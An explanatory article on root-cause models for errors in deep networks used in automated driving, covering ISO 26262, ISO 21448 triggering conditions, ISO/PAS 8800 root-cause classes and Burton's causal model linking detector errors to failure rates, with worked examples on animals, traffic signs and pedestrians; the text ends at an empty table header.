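# Error root-cause models for deep networks: how triggering conditions in the input activate functional insufficiencies

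## How an input condition turns a hidden weakness into an error

An error root-cause model describes how a deep network comes to cause harm. It links a wrong output to a weakness in the network, usually left over from development, and to the circumstances that exposed that weakness. Most such models come from automated driving, where deep networks detect pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs in camera images and laser scans. Safety engineers need these models because a network can miss a pedestrian even when the car's hardware and software all work as intended.

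A deep network is a mathematical function that consists of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on, and the result of the last layer is the network's prediction. For a camera image x, the prediction is typically a probability for each possible answer y, written p(y | x). Developers do not write rules for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post. As Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, explain, they record a dataset of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ might be an image and yᵢ the boxes that a person has drawn around the objects in it. An optimisation procedure, gradient descent, then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss

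L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which is small when the network gives high probability to the recorded answers.

The training loss measures error only on the training examples. Willers and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch argue that a network trained this way learns correlations between pixels and labels without the meanings or causes behind them, and that it makes errors wherever the dataset approximates the world poorly. Ordinary testing may not reveal this weakness, because test images often come from the same places and even the same recordings as the training images, and so have the same gaps.

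### Faults, errors and failures

In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined failure, error and fault in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, and many safety analyses still use their definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

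A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it. Suppose a program divides by a sensor reading and the programmer forgot to check for zero. The missing check is the fault, and a reading of zero activates it. Avižienis and colleagues call such an input the activation pattern. The resulting error spreads from one internal value to the next, and if it reaches the component's output, the component fails. For the larger system, that failure is a new fault, and the same sequence starts again at that level. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later computation overwrites the bad value or a redundant component supplies a correct one.

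In the division example, somebody can find the faulty line and correct it, but a trained network has no such line. The software that runs it may be flawless, and the weights are what the training produced. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) traces the difficulty to the specification: training data take the place of a detailed statement of the required behaviour, and for any but the most trivial task nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, since no network guarantees complete accuracy. Checks for errors such as division by zero remain useful for the platform that executes the network, but Burton considers them poorly suited to finding limitations inside the trained model.

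This misfit can be overstated. Avižienis and colleagues defined a fault broadly enough to include an inadequate specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) went further and argued that networks have faults of their own, in the topology, the learning algorithm or the training set, and that these show up as most software faults do, through an incorrect output for some input. Burton also keeps the chain, but with limits in the data or the architecture causing an insufficiency in the model, which certain inputs activate to produce an erroneous output. Repair does not carry over from conventional software, because a developer who adds data and retrains may change the network's answers to many inputs besides the one that went wrong.

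Khlaaf (2023) warns in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the terms fault, error and failure lack consistent meanings across standards. In the definitions Khlaaf adopts, a fault is the manifestation of an error, which reverses the order used by Avižienis and colleagues.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

The car industry split the problem between two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning random hardware failures and systematic faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), it rests on an implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO 26262 does not cover a detector that behaves exactly as it did at release but misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

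For such cases, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) issued a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system's specification or performance. ISO concedes that one could regard these insufficiencies as systematic faults, but justifies a separate standard because they require different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the separation because companies must keep the activities and documents of two frameworks consistent. But ISO 26262 alone would leave a large gap. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska et al. (2026) checked standards against five known limitations of deep networks and credited ISO 26262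 with addressing none of them and ISO 21448 with addressing several, including generalization and robustness. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, although ISO began work on a draft of its successor in July 2026.

### The cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448

The chain in ISO 21448 begins at design time with a functional insufficiency. This may be an insufficiency of specification, where the specification is inadequate or has a gap. ISO's example is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. It may also be a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's short range. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give the example of an object detector that finds too few of the obstacles ahead. Both types have a root cause, such as missing training data, and researchers have sorted these causes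 into classes.

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates a functional insufficiency at run time, setting off a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, lists fog, glare, twilight and potholes among the candidates. Several conditions can also build up gradually and act together. An error occurs only when both the insufficiency and a condition that triggers it are present.

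Activating an insufficiency in one component, such as the object detector, produces an output insufficiency, which is a wrong or inadequate output from that component. ISO calls the component's weakness a single-point insufficiency if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point insufficiency if it does so only when combined with weaknesses elsewhere in the car, as when a camera and a laser scanner would both have to miss the same object.

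Hazardous behaviour, such as a failure to brake, is behaviour of the whole vehicle. It creates a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. If the scenario contains conditions in which the hazard can lead to harm, the combination is a hazardous event. Harm follows if nobody controls the event in time.

The model is easier to follow as a narrative than as a set of definitions. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that ISO 21448 does not define hazardous behaviour, although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both types of insufficiency depend on the term. Defining it by its causes or consequences would therefore be circular. They propose starting with harm instead. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and the remaining terms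 follow from these. The original wording is adequate for describing an incident, but an engineer who wants to assign probabilities to the links needs to know exactly what each link is.

ISO defines a functional insufficiency as a weakness that contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established that contribution, engineers may call the weakness only a "potential" functional insufficiency. The label therefore depends on the weakness's later effects, and the weakness may not count as a cause in its own right.

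The analysis is bounded by the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as road types, weather, time of day and speed. Developers can use the ODD to decide what their data should cover, but only coarsely. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that nobody can specify an open road down to the level of colours, textures and pixels, so some gap between the dataset and the domain always remains. Koopman and Widen add that a car without a human driver must also keep itself within the ODD and respond safely when an unforeseen event pushes it outside.

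### An animal on the road

A car might have a camera-based detector trained on carefully labelled images of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but no animals, even though the car's operational design domain includes country roads where deer cross. This is plausible because developers usually train detectors on a fixed list of classes. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives a dead animal on the road as an example of a critical object that can fall outside that list.

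The root cause is the missing data. The functional insufficiency is the detector's inability to recognise animals reliably, and its type depends on what the developers specified. If their requirements never mentioned animals, it is an insufficiency of specification. If the requirements called for the detection of every large obstacle and the trained network fell short, it is an insufficiency of performance. The two types are hard to tell apart in a learned component, because the dataset largely serves as the specification. In either case, the car may drive for months without incident, and a search for malfunctions will find none.

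Then a deer steps into the lane at dusk. The deer is the triggering condition, perhaps together with the fading light. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the missed object as part of the trigger, along with any bad weather or unusual appearance that helped hide it. The detector reports an empty road. This output insufficiency is a false negative, an object that is present but not detected.

A network sometimes gets an unfamiliar input right, and sometimes gets it wrong harmlessly. Abrecht and colleagues describe a new kind of road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, no hazardous behaviour results. Similarly, the car would still brake if the detector labelled the deer a pedestrian, and it might brake if a radar registered something solid ahead.

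If nothing compensates for the missed deer, the car keeps its speed. This is the hazardous behaviour, even though the car has done nothing new. Putze and colleagues stress that such omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviours. The hazard is the potential for a collision. It becomes a hazardous event because the deer is in the car's path, close enough that the lack of braking can lead to a crash. If the detector had missed the same deer in a field beside the road, its output would have been just as wrong, but nobody would have noticed. A crash can still be avoided if the driver looks up and brakes or the deer runs out of the way.

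If neither happens, the car hits the animal. ISO 21448 takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262. That definition covers injury to people, so it includes the passengers' injuries but not the deer's death. Koopman and Widen compare these two standards with UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that includes the injury or death of animals among its losses.

Each link suggests a different remedy. The developers could add images of animals, keep the car off country roads, monitor the camera feed for unfamiliar inputs, or install a second sensor that works on another principle. Somebody who knows only that the car hit a deer cannot tell which of these would have helped.

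*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this sort of substitution in CARLA, a driving simulator. It uses pairs of routes with the same location and traffic, and changes one thing in the second route, sometimes replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate on the changed routes fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. This average covers 17 kinds of scenario, of which animals are a small part, so it supports the general mechanism more than the case of the deer.

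### Kinds of triggering condition

Most triggers that researchers study fall into three overlapping kinds. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use, as when electric scooters appeared on streets after developers had assembled their datasets. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to mislead the network, for example by placing a printed patch near a stop sign. Rare conditions occur so seldom that neither the training data nor any practical amount of test driving includes enough of them.

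Adversarial inputs do not fit the scheme neatly, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. Abrecht and colleagues nevertheless treat the adversarial patch as a triggering condition, because it leads through the same steps to a car that fails to stop. A harder problem, which affects all three kinds of trigger, is that engineers describe triggers in words such as glare, dusk or animal, while the network responds to pixel values. A condition that triggers an error may therefore not match anything a person would think to list. Willers and colleagues conclude that it is hardly possible to tell in advance which rare situations will be critical for the network.

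## Traffic-sign recognition: classifying the root causes

A car may miss a stop sign because its network was not trained on that design of sign, because heavy rain blurred the image, or because somebody stuck a patch on the sign. The wrong output is the same each time, but each cause needs a different remedy. Abrecht and colleagues therefore classify errors by their origins, using a list of safety concerns, which are sources of functional insufficiencies in a deep network. Engineers can apply both this list and a set of root-cause classes from ISO to traffic-sign recognition.

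### The root-cause classes of ISO/PAS 8800

The root-cause classes come from ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Experts from 17 countries developed it, according to the safety-testing company UL (2025). It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that contain AI and covers some that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance.

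Clause 6.7 contains the causal model: a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their safety impact. The model extends the concepts of ISO 21448 and adds an account of where a trained model's insufficiencies come from. Mickle and Nelson, in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a set of training slides for engineers, list three origins, each with its own clause of the specification:

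- **Data** (clause 11), for example a poor strategy for collecting images. A team that records only in dry months will have few images of signs in the rain.
- **Design** (clause 10), for example the way the developers optimised the model's parameters.
- **Requirements** (clause 9), for example a specification that omits temporary signs at roadworks.

Once engineers know the class, they know which clause to consult for remedies. However, Mickle and Nelson use the term "functional insufficiency" differently from ISO 21448. They describe a functional insufficiency in an AI component as a "systematic safety-related error", whereas in the standard the term means the weakness that causes an error.

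The root cause does not determine how dangerous an error is, so it makes sense to classify safety impact separately. The same gap in the data can cause a network to miss a stop sign or misread a parking sign.

Engineers look for these causes in the safety analysis of clause 13. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) says this analysis aims to find faults and errors that could violate a safety requirement, analyse their causes, and support measures against them. Suitable methods include fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from a component's possible failures. The results may lead to new requirements for the data, the design or the tests.

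Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate this with a module that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain. Under ISO 26262 the module had no safety rating, because the driver remained responsible. Their analysis still found a hazard: the car could mistake a similar road near a motorway for the motorway itself and offer the driver hands-off steering there. They also considered the module failing to detect that the car was about to leave its domain, and therefore required it to compute a confidence score at least five times a second and request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the score falls below 0.80. If testing shows that too much risk remains, engineers can raise the threshold, for example to 0.85.

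### A stop-sign detector, from requirement to measure

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a camera-based sign detector through the specification for the British standards body BSI. The example begins with the whole vehicle. Safety analysts set a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames will show each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

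- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the probability that the detector reports none must exceed 99% per frame.
- The detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement exists because a car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind. It is weaker than it looks, because at ten camera frames a second, a detector that barely meets the 99% limit could still report a phantom sign about every ten seconds. The car's safety therefore also depends on the decision software, which gathers evidence over several frames before it acts.

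Developers next have to turn these requirements into something they can measure on images. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of real signs the detector finds, the share of its reported signs that are real, and how well it locates them. The score measures location by intersection over union,

IoU = area of overlap between A and B / total area covered by A and B,

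where A is the box that a person drew around the sign and B is the box that the network predicted. Hawkins sets the minimum score at 0.90. A combined score can conceal a trade, since fewer phantom signs may make up for more missed ones. The developers must therefore also justify that a detector scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements.

The detector must reach this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some may never occur. Hawkins asks for data on every viable combination. The example dataset is fairly large, with about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 classes of sign. But one image of each class in each combination would require 74,304 images, even with this simplified list of conditions.

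When the developers check how the images are distributed, they find too few with heavy rain. This is a data-related root cause, and they have found it before training a network. Had they trained on the data as it was, the functional insufficiency might have been poor detection in heavy rain, with a downpour as the triggering condition and a missed stop sign as the output insufficiency. To address the gap, they add synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. They then check random samples of the generated images for relevance and accuracy.

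Abrecht and colleagues warn that a network trained on synthetic images may learn the wrong features if those images do not represent the conditions it will meet in use. The German images pose a related problem, because the car in the example will drive in Britain. The developers remove signs that British roads do not use, but this does not add British signs that German roads lack.

The developers train many candidate networks and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then assemble a separate dataset to verify it, with extra images of extreme conditions and of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images,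 and the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This test shows where the network reaches a limit, but comparing it with human drivers would also require relating the haze scale to real visibility and measuring how well people perform.

Fog beyond the limit is a known triggering condition. The developers can respond with more data, a different design or additional requirements. They can also renegotiate what the vehicle team asks of the detector, for example by letting the car operate only up to a certain fog density. This leaves the network's weakness in place but keeps the car out of conditions that would trigger it. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such limits to the people responsible for the larger system.

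### Bosch's fourteen safety concerns

ISO/PAS 8800 deals mainly with machine learning in general, and ISO leaves the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, outside its focus. The Bosch list is more specific. In 2020 Willers and colleagues named nine safety concerns:

1. training data that approximate the real world poorly
2. distributional shift over time
3. incomprehensible behaviour
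4. unknown behaviour in rare critical situations
5. unreliable confidence information
6. brittleness
7. inadequate separation of test and training data
8. dependence on labelling quality
9. metrics that give too little consideration to safety

After discussions with safety experts, Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen concerns in 2024. They divided the first concern into four, kept or extended the other eight, and added two, one about model building and one about the gap between what developers intend and what they get. They grouped the concerns by source, partly so that a company can assign each group to the right team.

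| Category | Safety concerns in the 2024 list |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limited specifiability of the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of that domain; distributional shift over time |
| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage between datasets during development; insufficient labelling quality; susceptibility to data biases; domain mismatch |
| Characteristics of deep networks | Idiosyncrasies of model building; difficulty of quantifying uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
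| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; performance evaluation that ignores safety; unknown predictions for rare cases |

**Distributional shift over time** comes from changes in the open world, such as new road signs, changing seasons, and aging cameras. Domain mismatch is also a difference between the training data and the data in use, but it comes from how developers collect or process images, for example with another type of camera. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the two because developers can choose their cameras but can't prevent changes in the open world.

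With **insufficient labelling quality**, wrong training labels cause the network to learn systematic errors, and wrong test labels make its performance look better or worse than it is. As an example of the care required, Hawkins notes that labellers must draw the box around the entire sign even when part of it is hidden. Labelling errors become more likely as the team grows and its members follow different habits.

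**The difficulty of quantifying uncertainty** stems partly from how classifiers produce their confidence values. A network typically computes a score z for each class it knows, then converts the scores into values that look like probabilities with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

These values always add up to 1 across the known classes. A network trained only on 43 classes of sign will therefore divide its confidence among those 43 even when a sign belongs to none of them, and it may assign most of the confidence to one class. For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues caution against treating the values as the probability that the answer is correct.

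**Performance evaluation that ignores safety** gives every object the same weight. A missed sign in the distance may count as much as one just ahead, and a test set full of large, unobstructed signs can produce a good average even if the model fails on the difficult cases. Hawkins's first requirement avoids part of this problem by specifying 80 metres, but computing mean average precision over all signs would reintroduce it.

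The Bosch categories only partly match ISO's classes. Limited specifiability belongs with requirements, labelling with data, and model building with design, but analysis and evaluation fit less well. Abrecht and colleagues define every safety concern as a source of functional insufficiencies, but a poor test does not by itself make a network miss a sign. Developers relying on a poor test can overlook an existing weakness or select the weaker of two networks. An engineer explaining a particular error should therefore ask separately why the weakness arose and why nobody found it.

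### An unseen sign that orders a stop

Abrecht and colleagues describe a new traffic sign that orders drivers to stop. The sign is within the system's scope, but the training data contained no similar signs. This gap is the safety concern, and the functional insufficiency is the network's inability to generalise to the new sign. When the car encounters the sign, which is the triggering condition, the network may fail to recognise it correctly. This failure is the output insufficiency, and if the car does not stop as a result, its behaviour is hazardous.

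The remedy depends on when the sign appeared. If it was already on the roads during development, the dataset covered the domain insufficiently, and the developers could have collected images of it. If a road authority introduced it after the car's release, the concern is distributional shift over time. The developers could not have recorded the sign earlier, so the manufacturer needs a way to detect unfamiliar signs in the field. A monitor that relied only on softmax confidence might miss them, for the reason given above.

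A wrong label does harm only through what the car does with it. Let a(y) be the action that the car takes when the network reports sign y. If the true sign is y and the network reports ŷ, the label is wrong whenever ŷ ≠ y, but the car's action changes only if

a(ŷ) ≠ a(y).

The car still stops if the network mistakes the new sign for an ordinary stop sign, because both labels lead to the same action, but it drives on if the network mistakes the new sign for a speed limit sign. A standard accuracy score counts each mistake as one error.

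Confusing the two signs is harmless only if they require exactly the same behavior. At an ordinary stop sign, a car may continue once the way is clear. If the new sign ordered drivers to wait for a signal, a car that mistook it for an ordinary stop sign would stop correctly but leave too early. Even when the confusion is harmless, the network still has the weakness, and Abrecht and colleagues point out that errors become more likely as a network keeps receiving unfamiliar inputs.

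Developers can sometimes merge signs that call for the same response into a single class. In Hawkins's example, they do this because the dataset contains too few warning signs for particular species of wildlife. The network can then no longer tell the species apart, which is acceptable as long as the car should respond to all of them the same way.

### How rare conditions become triggers

Safety engineers commonly treat risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity (how much harm it can cause). Training usually accounts only for exposure. The training loss is a sum over all the examples, so a rare situation contributes few terms, however dangerous it is.

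An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 images of signs, of which 9,990 show ordinary signs in clear weather and 10 show stop signs in heavy rain. Developers compare two networks:

| Invented figures | Loss on each clear image | Loss on each rainy stop sign | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.1029 |
| Network B | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.1101 |

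Training favours network A because its average loss is lower. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it can be converted back into that probability. For network A, the probability is about 90% on clear images but only 5% on stop signs in the rain. For network B, it is about 90% and 82%. Network A is therefore barely better on the common images and much worse on the rare, dangerous ones.

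Testing may not expose the problem. A test set of 2,000 images with the same proportions would contain two rainy stop signs, and misclassifying both would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The developers could release network A with an excellent score without having identified heavy rain as a triggering condition.

Abrecht and colleagues describe two ways to bring severity into training. Developers can give severe cases more weight in the loss, or they can include more of them in the data than would occur naturally. In the invented example, counting each rainy stop sign four times would be enough to make network B preferable. Both methods require someone to decide which cases are severe, and extra emphasis on rare cases can reduce performance on common ones. Hawkins's data requirements require equal numbers of every sign, which corrects for the rarity of some signs but gives a stop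 sign no more weight than a wildlife warning.

The same methods also require developers to know which conditions are missing, and the number of possible conditions is enormous. A thousand conditions that each affect one image in 100,000 would together affect up to 1% of all images, and collecting data for any one of them would barely change that total. More examples don't always help either, because a single sensor may not capture enough information, such as when something hides most of a pedestrian from the camera.

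### Where the component's targets come from

Both schemes help engineers explain why a network misses a target, but someone has to set the target first. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, in which Moritz Werling and three co-authors set out the safety case behind a BMW traffic-jam system, criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already divided the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into measurable performance requirements and assigned some of them to the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for this division. Werling and colleagues argue that ISO 21448 recommends it for highly automated cars but is vague about how to do it.

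The objection applies mainly to systems at Level 3 and above on the driving-automation scale. BMW's system is at Level 3, where drivers may take their eyes off the road. At lower levels, an attentive driver can correct many errors, so a manufacturer can set a modest target for the whole car and demonstrate it in road tests. Werling and colleagues give the example of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours. Without an attentive driver, perception has to be far more reliable, and demonstrating this in whole-car road tests would take a large fleet and many years.

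ISO deliberately places hazard and risk analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. This partly explains the omission, but it does not give those engineers a method. Hawkins's example has the same gap. It starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but it neither gives that number nor shows how to calculate the 95% requirement from it.

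Abbaspour and colleagues offer a way to check targets after setting them. They assign a measurable limit to each requirement, use tests to estimate the remaining risk, and compare that risk with a target for the vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements and repeat. This can correct a poor initial target, but it still depends on a model that connects the component's errors to the vehicle's risk. Werling and colleagues build such a model for the BMW system from data on individual components and simulations of the whole car. They otherwise accept much of ISO/PAS 8800, including its emphasis on data and development tools.

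### Revision of the specification

The 2024 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* is still the published version, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. An earlier plan would have split it into parts and kept it as a publicly available specification. ISO dropped that plan, and abandoned Part 2 in March.

On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two new projects, this time as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the series' vocabulary and concepts, so any change to the causal model would probably appear there. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will cover general requirements and the safety lifecycle, and later parts can add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. A companion report has been under way since June, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from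 the German standards institute DIN.

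## Pedestrian detection: a causal model tied to failure rates

Engineers who have found the root cause of a missed pedestrian still do not know how often the car will miss one, or whether that rate is acceptable. Burton connects these questions in a causal model that traces an error from its cause to a system failure and assigns a rate to that failure. The example is a network that detects pedestrians for an automated car. Burton does not fill in the model's numbers, so it gives a structure for a safety argument but does not measure any particular detector.

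The model separates the trained network from the larger machine-learning system that contains it. That system also includes post-processing software, which checks the network's output before the car acts on it. This software might discard outputs for images unlike the training data, compare the camera's detections with radar, or reject the detection of a pedestrian who appears to move impossibly fast.

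Suppose the network recognises wet, blurred figures unreliably because its training data contain few pedestrians in the rain. Heavy rain then triggers this insufficiency and the network misses a pedestrian at a crossing, which is a model error. In Burton's terms, the error leads to a failure only if post-processing does not compensate for it well enough, so that the system can act unsafely. If a comparison with radar reveals the pedestrian in time, the error does not lead to a failure.

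Engineers also have to define failure. Burton considers "detect a pedestrian in the road" too superficial as a requirement because it does not specify who counts as a pedestrian, how far away they may be, how much of the person may be hidden, or how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. The example's acceptance criterion instead requires the system to correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate and positional accuracy sufficient to avoid collisions, so missing a pedestrian in one image is not necessarily a failure.

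### The safety contract

Burton states the requirement as a contract:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here, I is the set of all possible inputs and M(i) is the system's output for input i. A(i) is true if the input satisfies the assumptions, for example that the camera works and the rain is no heavier than the specification allows. G(i, M(i)) is true if the output meets the guarantees, such as locating the pedestrian accurately enough.

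In logic, an implication with a false premise counts as true, so the contract requires nothing when an assumption fails. If the assumptions exclude snow, a detector could satisfy the contract while missing every pedestrian in a snowstorm. Someone must show separately that the assumptions hold on the road. Burton acknowledges this but does not pursue it.

Nobody can check the contract for every possible image, and a real network will break it for some of them. Burton therefore replaces "every input" with a probability. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain. The system is acceptably safe if

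[sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold] / [sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds] ≥ AC.

The left side is the probability that the system meets its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest tolerable value of that probability.

The randomness in this formula comes from which images the network encounters on the road. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses a similar sum for aircraft components and points out that a trained network is deterministic, meaning the same image always produces the same output. It has a failure rate only because some of the images it gets wrong turn up in use with some frequency.

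For an open road, nobody knows P(i). Burton substitutes a measured failure rate,

λ = (test inputs that satisfy A but violate G) / (test inputs that satisfy A),

and requires 1 − λ ≥ AC. This formula gives each test input the same weight. It approximates the true rate only if the test data contain easy and difficult conditions in about the same proportions as the driving.

### How the mix of conditions changes the rate

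The law of total probability makes this dependence visible. If F is a failure and every input is either rainy or dry, then

P(F) = P(F | rain) × P(rain) + P(F | dry) × P(dry).

In an invented case, developers test a detector on 10,000 inputs, of which 500, or 5%, show rain. The detector fails on 50 of the rainy inputs and 95 of the dry ones, so its failure rate is 10% in rain and 1% in dry weather. The car then enters service in a region where 20% of driving takes place in rain:

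- test data: 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0145, or 1.45%
- driving: 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0280, or 2.80%

If the acceptance criterion is 98%, the detector passes its test with 98.55% but meets its guarantees on only 97.20% of inputs on the road. The network is the same in both calculations. Testing on a million inputs with the same 5% share of rainy inputs would only estimate the 1.45% failure rate more precisely.

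The discrepancy equals the difference in the share of rain multiplied by the difference in failure rates between rain and dry weather, (0.20 − 0.05) × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.0135. A test set with too little rain causes no discrepancy if the detector fails equally often in rain and dry weather.

Engineers who know how often it rains can correct the overall failure rate by reweighting, as above. But the 10% failure rate in rain is itself an average. Suppose the detector fails on 4% of rainy inputs by day and 28% by night, and a quarter of the rainy test inputs were taken at night. If half of real driving in rain happens at night, the failure rate in rain is 16%, and the overall rate rises to 4%. Reweighting also cannot supply a rate for a condition missing from the test data. If 1% of driving takes place in snow and the developers have no images of snow, failures in snow could add up to one percentage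 point to the overall rate.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) split the errors of a real detector in this way. They trained YOLOv12, a widely used object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of driving images labelled with weather and time of day, and measured the detector's recall, the share of labelled people it found.

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
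| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% |

Rainy nights affect recall less here than rain does in the invented case. They account for 1.5% of the people, and raising their share to 20% would lower overall recall only from 65.3% to about 64%. Recall looks much worse in fog at dawn or dusk, but 22 people are too few to establish how much worse. Herd and colleagues put the expected recall there at 25%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 10% to 44%. The 25% figure includes one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which their method adds at the start. They suggest keeping the car out of such conditions or collecting more data before it drives in them.

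The method then weights each situation by its frequency and adds the results. In this experiment, the frequencies came from the same images as the errors, so the weighted recall matched the pooled 65.3%. Engineers would need frequencies from actual driving to correct a mismatch like the one in the rain example.

The split also depends on correct weather labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the foggy category, even a small number visibly inflated the estimate for fog. Finer categories leave many combinations almost empty. For example, the category for trucks on foggy nights contained a single truck, which the detector missed.

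### Four categories of evidence

A failure rate at the end of the causal chain does not show which part of the chain to fix, so Burton asks for four categories of evidence, each addressing a different part.

In Category 1, engineers measure λ directly by running the complete system on a test set and counting the failures. The lower the tolerable rate, the more exact this estimate has to be. Burton wants the test inputs both to represent the domain and to expose failures. These aims conflict because a test set with many difficult cases reveals more weaknesses but overstates how often they cause failures in practice. Engineers can meet both aims by recording the condition of each input and reweighting the results by how common each condition is in the domain.

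Category 2 concerns the network's insufficiencies and the errors they produce. Engineers might search for triggering conditions by altering images, measure how much sensor noise the network tolerates, or draw heat maps of the pixels that influenced a wrong output. They also examine how the errors are distributed, because post-processing can often filter out occasional errors scattered across the domain, but consecutive errors are harder to remove. Two networks with the same average error rate can therefore result in different failure rates for the car.

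Category 3, operation-time measures, addresses the step from model error to system failure. Engineers judge these measures by their diagnostic coverage, the share of potentially hazardous errors caught. If a network misses 2% of pedestrians and post-processing catches 90% of those misses, 0.2% of pedestrians remain undetected. Burton also includes measures outside the machine-learning system, such as driving more slowly in bad weather, which lower the performance required of the detector.

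Category 4 covers design-time measures, which act between the cause and the insufficiency. Developers can set stricter criteria for the training data, choose another kind of network, adjust its settings, or narrow the conditions in which the car operates. A balanced training set shows that they addressed a cause but not that the insufficiency shrank, so Burton relies on categories 1 and 2 to establish whether a design-time measure worked.

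Developers repeat this cycle until the argument is convincing. Burton expects that for many applications it never will be unless developers restrict where the system operates or how often it has to be available.

### Three rows of the pedestrian analysis

Burton applies the chain to the pedestrian detector in a table of errors, insufficiencies, causes and countermeasures. Three of its rows, slightly reworded, differ in where engineers can interrupt the chain:

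| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
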